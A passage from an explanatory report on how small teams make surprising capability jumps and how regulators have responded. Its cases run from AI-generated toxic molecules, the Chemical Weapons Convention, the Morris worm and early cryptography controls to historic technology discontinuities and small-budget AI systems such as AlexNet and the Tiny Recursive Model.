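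His more important objection was that predicting toxicity is far from making a weapon. The software could not reliably predict whether anyone could make a molecule at a reasonable cost. Many promising drugs fail in testing, and predicted poisons would too. A weapon also needs properties other than toxicity. Governments that want chemical weapons already have deadly ones to choose from, and existing antidotes should also work against new nerve agents. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, made a similar point to Scientific American, citing the history of weapons programmes, in which "what seems possible theoretically may not be possible in practice".

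These objections make the number 40,000 much less alarming. King's College London described the molecules as "highly toxic", but nobody had measured the toxicity of any except the already known agents. The test showed that a small company could cheaply produce a long list of candidates, but not how many of them would work. Elana Fertig, a researcher at Johns Hopkins, thought that such a list could still speed up developing a weapon. If so, the software would save time on one early step, and the size of the danger would depend on how hard the later steps remain. Part of von Csefalvay's case rests on what software could not do in 2022 and may weaken as software improves, but his point that existing agents are already deadly enough does not depend on software.

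The disagreement extends to policy. Urbina, Ekins and their co-authors recommended better training, controlled access to models and a hotline for reporting anyone designing toxic molecules for harmful purposes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought regulation could be premature without evidence that the technology makes weapons easier to develop. Von Csefalvay feared that rules would burden honest researchers and do nothing to stop a determined government.

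### A ban by purpose, with thresholds by quantity

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, controls dangerous chemicals through a general ban that depends on purpose and a system of declarations and inspections that depends mostly on quantity.

The ban covers every toxic chemical, and every ingredient used to make one, unless someone has it for a permitted purpose and in a type and amount that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, agriculture, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons, according to the treaty text published by the OPCW, which oversees the Convention. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that a chemical intended as a weapon counts as one whether or not it appears on any list. The drafters wanted the ban to cover future chemicals as well as known ones, according to The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*. The ban therefore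 avoids the problem with the American list of dangerous agents, which did not include mousepox.

Inspectors can't check every chemical, so the Convention also has lists, called schedules, that tell governments what to declare. Schedule 1 has the strictest rules and includes the nerve agents described above. No country may hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. The table gives the rules for making them, from the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

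| Where the chemical is made | Yearly limit | Government approval | Declaration and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One main facility per country | 1 tonne for the whole country | Required | Required |
| One additional facility for work on protection | 10 kg | Required | Required |
| Other facilities for research, medicine or drugs | 10 kg each | Required | Required |
| Laboratories for research, medicine or drugs | Less than 100 g each | Not required by the treaty | Not required |

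The limit in the last row spares ordinary research laboratories a lot of paperwork, much as compute thresholds do for small AI developers. The limits make sense if the main worry is an army, which needs tonnes of a chemical agent. They are less reassuring about a murderer or a terrorist, since a few grains of VX can kill a person. The Convention sets higher thresholds for its other schedules, and a newly discovered compound may not be on any of them.

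The general ban has no such gap. It applies to a single gram in a private laboratory as much as to a stockpile, and countries write it into national law so that it binds individuals as well as governments. Kiribati's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 2006*, for example, has separate offences for chemical weapons in general and for Schedule 1 chemicals. But inspectors can't measure purpose the way they measure quantity. Member countries can demand short-notice inspections of any site, including undeclared ones, as OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* explains, but some government first has to suspect that something is wrong.

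If Schrader made his discovery today, he would be doing permitted agricultural research on an unlisted compound and would have nothing to declare. The compound would legally become a chemical weapon only when someone decided to develop it for harming people, which in his case happened after he reported it to the army. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals also had nothing to declare, because it made no chemicals and its purpose was to study misuse. Someone who wanted a weapon could run the same program on the same kind of computer, and an inspector who counted chemicals would see no difference.

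## What unexpected capabilities have small teams found in computing?

A finished computer program can do damage as soon as someone runs it, whereas a chemist who identifies a deadly molecule still has to make it. In October 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, began writing a program to show how poor internet security was. The internet then connected about 60,000 computers, mostly at research institutions. His program was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. It got in by exploiting flaws in common software and guessing passwords.

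Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without drawing attention or slowing anything down, according to the Second Circuit's opinion in his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991). He added a check to stop copies from piling up on one machine. He feared that other programmers would use the check to block the worm, so he let some extra copies through, but far more got through than he had expected. Eichin and Rochlis, who took the worm apart with other programmers at MIT, reported in *With Microscope and Tweezers* (1989) that the check was also faulty.

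Morris released the worm on the evening of November 2 from a computer at MIT, to hide where it came from. By early the next morning it had reached thousands of machines, and many slowed drastically or crashed because they were running so many copies. Morris had wanted the worm to spread, so only the size of the effect was an accident. The size of the effect also led people to notice the worm. Computer experts later said that a slightly better version could have gone unnoticed for weeks while it changed people's files.

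### How many computers?

Most accounts say that the worm infected about 6,000 computers. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report from the US Congress's audit office, traced the number to press stories. Someone at MIT had estimated that the worm infected 10% of the machines there, and others apparently applied that share to the whole internet. But vulnerable machines may have been more common at MIT than elsewhere. A Harvard researcher who asked users across the network put the total between 1,000 and 3,000. Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* put it between 3,000 and 6,000, based on other people's estimates. Nobody made an official count, partly because no organization was responsible for it.

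Estimates of the cost are even less precise. The Harvard researcher suggested between $100,000 and $10 million. The bottom of that range is too low, since two government laboratories alone reported losses of $72,500 and $100,000, mostly in staff time. The worm destroyed no files and revealed no private data.

### The warning, the trial and the response team

When Morris saw what was happening, he called a friend at Harvard, and at about half past three in the morning they sent out an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm. It contained a detail that, as far as Eichin and Rochlis knew, no one else had yet worked out. But the network was clogged, and many sites had shut down their mail to protect themselves. The message took more than a day to reach some of the people who needed it, and by then they had found their own solutions.

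A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal, he argued that prosecutors should have had to prove that he meant to cause damage. The Second Circuit held that they had to prove only that he meant to enter the computers without permission. Under that ruling, people who break in deliberately are responsible for harm they never intended, but someone who gets into another person's files by accident is not. The ruling also gives anyone in Morris's position a reason to send warnings anonymously or not at all.

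University programmers did most of the work of stopping the worm. Many people who noticed it had not known whom to tell, and at a meeting on November 8 researchers and officials called for a central place to report problems and get solutions. DARPA (1988), the Pentagon research agency that had started the internet's predecessor, then announced a Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) with a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. One copy of the announcement is dated December 6 and another December 13, five or six weeks after the worm.

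CERT's job was to connect experts with the people affected and to help find and repair flaws before the next emergency. It would coordinate outside specialists because, as DARPA acknowledged, no single organization could have all the expertise. By comparison, the United States created its biosecurity board three years after the mousepox paper. The worm had disrupted most of the country's major research centres, whereas the altered mousepox virus had harmed nobody outside a laboratory, and it is easier to organize a response to damage that people can see.

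### Public-key cryptography

Public-key cryptography was not an accidental discovery. Its inventors were looking for it, and the surprise was the government's.

Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which meant meeting or trusting a courier. Public-key cryptography removes that need. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encode a message, and keeps a second, private key to decode it.

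In the autumn of 1974, Ralph Merkle proposed a way for strangers to communicate securely. It was his project for an undergraduate course at Berkeley. Merkle recalls in *Public-Key Cryptography* that his teacher rejected it. He rewrote it, got little more interest, and dropped the course to keep working on the idea. Another Berkeley professor told him to publish it and "win fame and fortune". The journal he chose sent his paper to an experienced cryptographer, who replied that it was "not in the main stream of present cryptography thinking". The editor was bothered that Merkle cited no earlier work, but there was none he could have known about. The journal took almost three years to publish the paper.

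In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published "New Directions in Cryptography", which set out the principles of public-key cryptography. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT produced RSA, a practical public-key system that became one of the most widely used. *Scientific American* described it that August, and 7,000 people wrote in for a copy of the technical report.

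None of them knew that mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had made the discovery first. Ellis, in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, explains that in the 1960s the armed forces were struggling to distribute enormous numbers of secret keys. Everyone, including Ellis, thought it obvious that secure messages required a shared secret, so nobody looked for an alternative. Then he came across a wartime report from the Bell telephone company about a way for the listener, rather than the speaker, to disguise speech. The report showed him that this assumption was wrong. One night in bed, he worked out a proof in a few minutes that the same could be done with written messages.

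Ellis could not find a practical method, but two colleagues did. NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* (2021) credits Ellis with the first one, but Ellis credits Cocks and describes his own number theory as weak. Ellis's account is more convincing because he had no reason to play down his part. The table compares the dates of the secret and public papers.

| Idea | Secret paper at GCHQ | Public paper | Gap |
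|---|---|---|---|
| Secure messages without a shared secret are possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years, 5 months |
| The system now called RSA | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years, 5 months |
| The Diffie–Hellman method of agreeing on a key | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months |

The last gap is misleadingly short, because Williamson had the idea long before he wrote it up. Merkle's rejected proposal shortens the first gap to less than five years. Working outside GCHQ, Merkle and Hellman also published a different kind of public-key system that the British had not thought of, though it turned out to be weak.

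Merkle's reviewer and the experts at GCHQ both believed at first that people could not communicate securely without sharing a secret key in advance. If a regulator had asked a leading cryptographer in 1975 whether Merkle's student project deserved attention, the cryptographer would probably have said no.

### Attempts to restrain publication

The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and until the 1970s it had almost no competition at home. It accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no secret material, but according to an internal history quoted in Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), the agency regarded their technique as classified, and "now it was out in the open". The NSA had reviewed and approved the government grant that Rivest used to develop RSA. According to the same history, his proposal was so general that the agency "did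 not spot the threat".

In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the engineering society that published Hellman's papers, warning that publishing or presenting work on cryptography might break the law on arms exports. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters discovered that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee found that he had acted on his own initiative (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*).

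Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that publishing was legal and that the university would defend him, but that he could go to jail if he lost. Two of his students were due to present papers at a conference that October. After talking to their families, they stood on the stage while Hellman spoke for them, and the government took no action.

The government did act against two other groups. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device and was ordered to keep it secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. Both cases caused an uproar, and the government withdrew the orders in 1978.

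Bobby Ray Inman, who became director of the NSA on the day Meyer wrote his letter, went to California to find out why academics cared about codes. As far as he knew, the only early buyers of encryption outside governments were drug dealers. The researchers told him that businesses were connecting their computers and would need protection that the government was not going to provide. Inman still wanted a law to restrict the research, but he found no support for it in Congress or the White House.

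He settled for a voluntary system. From the early 1980s, authors could send the NSA their papers when they submitted them to journals, and the agency could suggest changes or delays, which the authors were free to reject. By 1982 it had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and it reached an agreement with the authors both times. Wallerstein thought this would be hard to copy in other fields. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who wrote fewer than 100 papers a year, and the agency reviewing them understood the subject.

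The NSA itself worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, and it expected the danger to grow as more people entered the field. This is a serious weakness in a voluntary scheme, since the most important paper may come from someone who has never heard of the reviewers or does not see why they would care. The scheme lasted about a decade and then, in Inman's words, "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. Gregory Breit's committee on fission papers had been helped by the war and had faced no such commercial demand.

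### Limits by key length

The government had more success controlling what companies could sell. A code's key is a string of ones and zeros, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper might have to try. In the 1970s the NSA tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key in a planned national standard from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. In the early 1990s American companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys had no more than 40 bits.

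Like a compute threshold, a limit on key length lets officials check a number instead of making a hard judgment about danger. But a fixed number becomes a less useful guide each year as computers get faster. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that could try about 90 billion keys a second. The table shows how long the machine would have needed to try every key of each length.

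| Key length | Where it was used or proposed | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Export limit of the early 1990s | 12 seconds |
| 48 bits | The NSA's proposal for the national standard | 52 minutes |
| 56 bits | The national standard as adopted | 9 days |
| 64 bits | The length before the NSA intervened | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | PGP, from 1992 | About 10²⁰ years |

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a program for encrypting email and files, and released it for free in June 1991. Other people put it on the internet, and copies soon turned up abroad. Federal investigators looked into whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition for about three years. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging him, and by then people all over the world had the program.

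The export limits held back encryption in commercial products, even inside the United States, because many companies did not want to make separate versions for home and abroad. The limits were effective against businesses that had products to sell and could lose their licences, but did little to stop one man who was giving his program away. In the late 1990s, under pressure from industry, the government loosened the rules in stages, and in January 2000 it dropped the limit on key length for most retail products.

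The NSA turned out to have overestimated the harm from public encryption and underestimated its benefits. Inman later said that foreign governments and others took up strong encryption much more slowly than he had expected, and Hellman pointed out that people who did use it often made mistakes that let eavesdroppers in. After foreign hackers stole parts of the design of the F-35 fighter jet, Inman came to think that weak private security was a danger to the country. He said that if he could make the decision again, he would ask how quickly good encryption could reach the public. Hellman also had regrets, though he still thought he had been mostly right to publish. He admitted that he had decided out of ego and then found reasons for it, and that the subject "could have been something as bad as inventing nuclear weapons".

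### Meltdown and Spectre

In 2017 several groups independently found that most modern processors had design flaws, later named Meltdown and Spectre, that could let one program read another's data. Jann Horn, a security researcher at Google, reported them to the chip companies in June. By the end of the year, teams at Graz University of Technology in Austria and at Cyberus Technology, a small German company, had also found Meltdown, and a group that included the American cryptographer Paul Kocher had found Spectre.

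These people looked for security flaws professionally, so the discovery was not an accident, but the number of machines affected was a surprise. Almost every personal computer, server and smartphone in use had at least one of the flaws, and some chips had carried them for about twenty years. Researchers had been publishing work on related leaks for some time, which helps explain why several groups found the flaws at about the same time, after apparently nobody had for two decades.

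The companies and researchers kept quiet while engineers prepared fixes, and planned a joint announcement for January 9, 2018. They had to bring it forward to January 3 because Linux, a widely used operating system, is written in public, and outsiders had noticed programmers rushing through large, poorly explained changes. Intel later told members of Congress that it had not informed the US government's computer emergency team until the news was out.

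### How long does a secret last?

Suppose one team makes a discovery that ten other groups could also make, each with a one-in-ten chance in any year. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 65% within a year (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and 88% within two. Real groups read the same papers and use the same tools, so their discoveries tend to come at around the same time, as they did with Meltdown. A long quiet period is therefore weak evidence that a secret is safe, and an official who hears about a discovery from one team should assume that another may already have made it.

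The known cases probably make rediscovery look more common than it is. People learn that two groups found the same thing only when both disclose it, and a secret that nobody else has found goes unrecorded.

Secrecy can still be useful if someone uses the time it provides. Companies had seven months between Horn's report and the announcement to write fixes for billions of devices. GCHQ kept its work secret until 1997, two decades after others had published the same methods, and by then the secrecy concealed little more than the fact that Britain had been first.

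### When copying is free

Misusing the mousepox result or the 40,000 molecules from North Carolina would have required a laboratory and a lot of skill. Morris wrote his worm in a matter of weeks, and it spread across the country in a night, running on other people's machines. He did not have to buy materials or build a factory, so no supplier or inspector had a chance to stop him.

The interval is this short only for a finished program. Someone who merely knows that a flaw exists still has to write a program that exploits it, which can be difficult. The teams at MIT and Berkeley that reconstructed the worm's code realized that the knowledge needed to write such a program would get out. But they withheld the code itself, because someone could easily have altered a copy and released a more destructive version before people had repaired their machines. Eichin and Rochlis instead published a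 detailed explanation, which they thought would be more useful to most readers anyway.

Repairs can be copied just as freely. Programmers at Berkeley sent out their first fix by five in the morning, less than twelve hours after the worm appeared, and most sites had removed it within two days. No one could develop and distribute a vaccine nearly that fast. But a repair works only if people receive it, trust it and install it. Sites that had disconnected from the network could not get the fixes. GAO reported that researchers at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, received conflicting advice and had no expert there to tell them which to follow. More than a month later, several manufacturers had reportedly still not supplied repairs for the flaws that Morris had used. One major vendor explained that a single repair could require about twelve versions for its different machines, each of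 which had to be checked for new flaws.

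## How often does a small team's find become a large jump in capability?

People remember the mousepox virus, nuclear fission and the Morris worm because they were dramatic. Many other teams have made odd discoveries that came to nothing, and few people write about those. To learn how often a discovery leads to a large jump in capability, we need a count that also includes technologies that improved steadily.

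AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, made one of the few attempts at such a count. Its researchers wanted to know whether AI was likely to advance suddenly, so they looked at how often other technologies had. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace reported on 37 trends, such as the height of the tallest structure and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. (The project's main page lists 38.)

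### Measuring a jump in years

The researchers measured a jump by how long it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* gives a clear example. Until 1986, the highest temperature at which any known material conducted electricity without resistance had been rising by about 0.41 degrees a year. The record then went from 35 degrees above absolute zero in 1986 to 93 in 1987:

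(93 − 35) ÷ 0.41 ≈ 141 years of progress

The increase took one year, so it put the record about 140 years ahead of schedule.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020) defines a large jump as at least 100 years of progress at once and a moderate one as 10 to 100. The researchers called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation of it would have reached the new record. They found ten events that caused large, robust jumps and five that caused moderate, robust ones. Another 48 events put some trend at least ten years ahead, but those trends were too short or irregular to show that anything remarkable had happened.

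The measured size of a jump can depend heavily on which curve the researchers fit to the old data. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of a steady or exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of an accelerating curve that fits the records for warships better. Grace still counts it among the ten. She expects many small errors in the data but would be surprised if corrections changed more than three entries on the list.

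### What the ten jumps needed

The other nine are Egypt's Pyramid of Djoser, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun (a German cannon of the First World War), nuclear weapons, intercontinental missiles and the superconductor of 1987. Most took a lot of money and labour. Nuclear weapons put the power of explosives about 7,000 years ahead of the trend, and the project that built them cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

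Only two men, John Alcock and Arthur Brown, made the Atlantic flight, but they flew a modified bomber. The jump was also not much of a surprise. Planes had been getting faster for years without being able to cross an ocean, and once they could fly far enough, all those gains in speed counted at once. Grace thinks anyone following the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump that missiles brought in the same way.

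The superconductor is the best candidate for a jump that began with a small team. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller worked on the problem at IBM's Zurich laboratory for three years as a confidential "submarine project", according to the University of Zurich. But the material they found in 1986 was only 26 years ahead of the trend, and Grace does not count that jump as robust. The 140-year jump came from a related material the following year. By then hundreds of laboratories around the world had joined the search, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (1987) on the pair's Nobel Prize.

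AI Impacts also examined AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program that helped start the current boom in AI, and did not count it as a robust jump. AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% of the images in an annual contest, while every entrant in the two previous years had mislabelled at least 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts it three to six years ahead of the trend, depending on the measure of error, which is less than the ten-year minimum.

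Years of earlier progress are an awkward unit for a field that moves this fast. The contest had been running for only two years, so a six-year lead over the trend was three times as long as the contest's history. The unit is also a poor measure of importance. Penicillin caused no jump in the American syphilis figures that AI Impacts checked, while the *Great Eastern*, which lost money for years, caused an enormous jump in ship size. And progress that looks smooth to the few specialists who track a measure can still surprise everyone else, including the officials responsible for oversight.

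### From a list of jumps to a rate

Twelve of the 38 trends that AI Impacts studied, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. The group had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, partly by asking the public for suggestions, so it treats this figure as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are in similar trends.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid this problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, which nobody had compiled with jumps in mind. He read about each one and judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big and assumed that about a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%.

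The assumption of a third was a guess, but it has some support. AI Impacts had studied seven of the technologies that Sempere thought had plausibly made a big jump, and found large, robust jumps in three of them. Applying that share to his 12 would give about 5 in 50.

Sempere's list is biased toward technologies that mattered, because those are the ones that get into histories. It leaves out most of those that failed, so 8% may be too high for an ordinary technology. He also suspected that his interest in jumps made him more likely to see them. But a strict test excludes jumps that probably happened but are poorly documented. Sempere's example is the fall in book prices after the invention of the printing press, which AI Impacts did not count as robust.

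Sempere found that the technologies that made a big jump did so after an average of 88 years, counting from 1750 or from the start of the technology if that was later. From this he roughly estimated the yearly chance of a jump as 1% for a technology that will jump at some point, and 0.1% for one picked from the list without knowing whether it will. At the 0.1% rate, someone watching 50 technologies would see a large, robust jump about once every 20 years.

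If one in ten of those jumps began with a small team, as the superconductor arguably did, the wait for a jump from a small team would be about 200 years. But one case in ten is very weak evidence. Even if the ten were a random sample, the true share could easily be below 1% or above 40%. Nobody knows how many technologies to count, either. The 200-year figure assumes 50, and with 5,000 the wait would be two years.

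Both studies count technologies, and each technology contains many separate discoveries. The chance that any one discovery by a small team will lead to a large jump must therefore be far below 8%. Neither study shows how far below, because nobody has counted the discoveries that didn't lead to a large jump.

Grace found that the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and that in 14 of them at least one of these changes coincided with a jump. For example, the superconductor record rose by 5.7 degrees a year after the jump of 1987, compared with 0.41 before it. Grace made this comparison quickly and wants someone to check it, but if it is right, the first surprise in a field is a reason to expect more.

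### Are small teams more likely to change direction?

If small teams are especially good at opening new directions, they might deserve more attention than these rates suggest. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) argued in *Small Teams Disrupt* that they are. The paper used citations to measure whether each of more than 65 million scientific papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014 displaced earlier work or built on it.

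For papers, the measure sorts later papers into three groups. Some cite the paper but none of the works in its reference list (F), some cite both (B), and some cite only the works in the reference list (R). Then:

**disruption = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)**

If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite only its sources and two cite both, the score is (6 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.4. A score of 1 means that the new paper has completely replaced its sources in later citations, and −1 means that every paper that cites it also cites them.

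Disruption scores fell steadily as teams grew. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), an earlier version of the work, reported that solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write one of the most cited 5% of papers, but 72% more likely to write one of the most disruptive 5%. Papers by small teams also took longer to attract attention, which would make important discoveries harder to spot by watching citations.

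Other researchers soon challenged the measure. Reference lists have grown longer over the years, and a longer list makes it more likely that later papers will cite something on it, which lowers the score. Teams have grown over the same period. After correcting for this, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, found that scores rose very slightly with team size. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that the critics had counted only five years of citations. When they counted ten years or more, the advantage of small teams came back. (Wu had also worked on the original study.)

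Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tried to settle the argument by running the analysis in 320 ways. Larger teams had significantly lower scores in 222 of them and significantly higher scores in 38. Of the 60 versions Leibel and Bornmann considered sound, 58 favoured small teams. But the effect was tiny. Going from two authors to seven lowered the score by about 5% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, compared with a 30% difference between a typical author and one at the threshold of the most disruptive tenth.

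Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, concluded that the advantage of small teams comes largely from the disruption formula. When they randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of solo authors, the scores rose with team size. They also designed a new measure that compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the results. On this measure, the average score rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

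Huang and Xie tested the new measure on six collections of papers that experts had singled out, including Nobel Prize-winning work. In every collection, a celebrated paper scored higher than an ordinary one at least 94% of the time, compared with 26% to 79% under the old formula. But the new measure may partly reflect popularity, because more citations can raise a paper's score, and celebrated papers and papers by large teams both tend to collect more of them. Suppose that 100 later papers cite the older work a new paper refers to, and that no later paper cites both. The new paper scores 0.5 if 100 papers cite it and 0.9 if 900 do.

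The evidence does not justify expecting more surprises from smaller teams. The effect is either very small or reversed, and most of the debate is about whether teams of two authors differ from teams of seven or ten, all of which would be small by a major lab's standards. James Evans, one of the original researchers, also expects most attempts at discovery to fail. He told the University of Chicago that funders should back many small, separate efforts to improve the odds that one succeeds.

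Disruption is also a poor guide to capability. Wu and his colleagues' example of a disruptive paper describes a theoretical model that started new lines of research. Their example of a paper that scored low reports the making of a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter predicted decades earlier. It scored low because later authors kept citing the earlier work, but of the two papers, only this one described something new that people could do.

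### From a find to a usable capability

A find shows that something is possible, but it becomes a usable capability only when people can apply it reliably enough to matter. Hahn and Strassmann split uranium in December 1938, and the first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945, according to the National Park Service. In between, the United States built an industry that employed 130,000 people at its peak and had spent $2.2 billion by the end of the war, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work*.

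Other physical discoveries also took years to become useful. The Germans began building a tabun factory in 1939, but production took more than two years to start, partly because tabun was so dangerous to handle, according to the University of Birmingham's *Nerve gas*. Bacteria that could copy foreign genes led to human insulin only after Genentech, a young biotechnology company, joined with the drug company Eli Lilly to develop a way to produce it, according to the Science History Institute's *Herbert W. Boyer and Stanley N. Cohen*. The new superconductors were brittle ceramics, and Scientific American's *The “Woodstock of Physics” Is Finally Living Up to Its Promise* reports that learning to make them into tape for magnets took a couple of decades.

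| Find | Usable capability | Time between | What filled the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission, 1938 | First bomb test, 1945 | 6.5 years | Scarce materials, $2.2 billion, 130,000 workers |
| Tabun, 1936 | Factory production, 1942 | About 6 years | A special factory and dangerous labour |
| Bacteria that copy foreign genes, 1973 | Approved human insulin, 1982 | 9 years | More research, a production process, official approval |
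| High-temperature superconductors, 1986 | Tape for magnets | About 20 years | Learning to shape a brittle material |
| Principles of public-key cryptography, 1976 | RSA, 1977 | Less than a year | Three researchers looking for the right mathematics |
| Idea for the Morris worm, 1988 | Release, November 1988 | Weeks | One student's programming |

The end points are matters of judgment. The one for superconductors could be much later, since *Large-scale commercialization of high-temperature superconducting wires and challenges in compact fusion* (Yamada, 2024) describes a promising application as emerging only after nearly 40 years. The table also includes only finds that people managed to use. No known weapon is based on the mousepox result or the 40,000 molecules from North Carolina, so those intervals have no end.

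The people who made the physical discoveries could not have turned them into large capabilities alone. Someone had to buy materials, build a plant or hire a workforce, which gave outsiders years to notice. Outsiders did not always do so. Allied intelligence, for example, failed to recognize the tabun programme.

When a discovery consists only of software, most of this work is unnecessary, as it was for Morris. The table suggests that the interval will then be weeks or months, but two computing cases are weak evidence.

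Some software will still take longer. A missing idea can hold it up, as when GCHQ needed almost four years to get from Ellis's proof to a practical method. People may also be slow to adopt it. Phil Zimmermann, for example, released PGP fourteen years after RSA was invented. And if a program's output is a design for a molecule, someone still has to make the molecule, so the delays of chemistry still apply.

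An AI method may also need far more computation before it becomes powerful. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about five million times as many operations as training the original transformer, and Meta had to assemble thousands of chips to do it. Scaling up a discovery like this requires purchases that outsiders can notice, which gives them some time to react. They would have much less warning of a discovery that works on computers people already own.

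## Which AI surprises have come from outside the major labs?

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student at the University of Toronto, trained an image-recognition program called AlexNet in his bedroom at his parents' house. He built it with a fellow student, Ilya Sutskever, and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. Training took five to six days on two video-game graphics cards that cost about $500 each. In the annual image-recognition contest, the team lowered its error rate from 16.4% to 15.3% by averaging several networks and using extra pictures. The runner-up's error rate was 26.2%.

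AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet contest surprised the field, but it was hardly an accident. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton had expected to do well, and Sutskever had been arguing that a large enough neural network, trained on enough pictures, was bound to win. Most computer vision specialists wrote their own rules for picking out edges and shapes, and they thought neural networks had little future. Within a few years, nearly everyone in the contest was using neural networks.

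The hardware method of counting operations gives a rough figure for the training. Each card could in theory perform 1.58 trillion operations a second, and a third of that is a reasonable guess for what it achieved:

2 × (1.58 × 10¹²) × 475,200 seconds × ⅓ ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

A server with eight H100s could do the same work in less than three minutes.

### Trained from scratch on a small budget

In the autumn of 2017, an anonymous Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos in which he had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous actresses. He told Samantha Cole, who broke the story for Vice's technology site Motherboard that December, that he was just a programmer interested in machine learning. He had used free software and pictures from public websites, and he doesn't seem to have started from anyone else's trained model. An AI researcher Cole consulted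 thought an ordinary graphics card could do the job in hours. A good gaming card of the time would have performed about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations in a day.

Film studios could already replace an actor's face, but at much greater expense. The man who posted the videos knew what he was making, so this was not an accident either, and the harm to the women in them began with the first one he posted. Within weeks another user had released an application that let people with no programming experience do the same. Reddit banned the forum in February 2018, when it had about 90,000 subscribers, but by then the software was on other sites. Deeptrace, a security company, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online in 2019 and classified 96% of them as pornography made without consent.

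Small models can still outperform large ones. In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, published the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters, compared with AlexNet's 60 million. It solves puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI, a series of tests in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The model drafts an answer, then repeatedly corrects it using the same small network. Jolicoeur-Martineau had started from another group's design, which was nearly four times as large, and found that simplifying it improved its performance.

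Her model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model that must be many thousands of times larger, scored 37% and 5%. But xAI's Grok 4 was already ahead of both, at 67% and 16%, and in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The small model can only do the kinds of puzzles it trained on, and can't hold a conversation or write a program.

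Training the model for the ARC puzzles took about three days on four H100s. This is at most 4 × 10²⁰ operations, assuming 40% utilization, and would cost about $520 at Heim's rate of $1.80 an hour. The model is much smaller than AlexNet, but it may have taken 800 times as much computation to train because it repeatedly revises its drafts.

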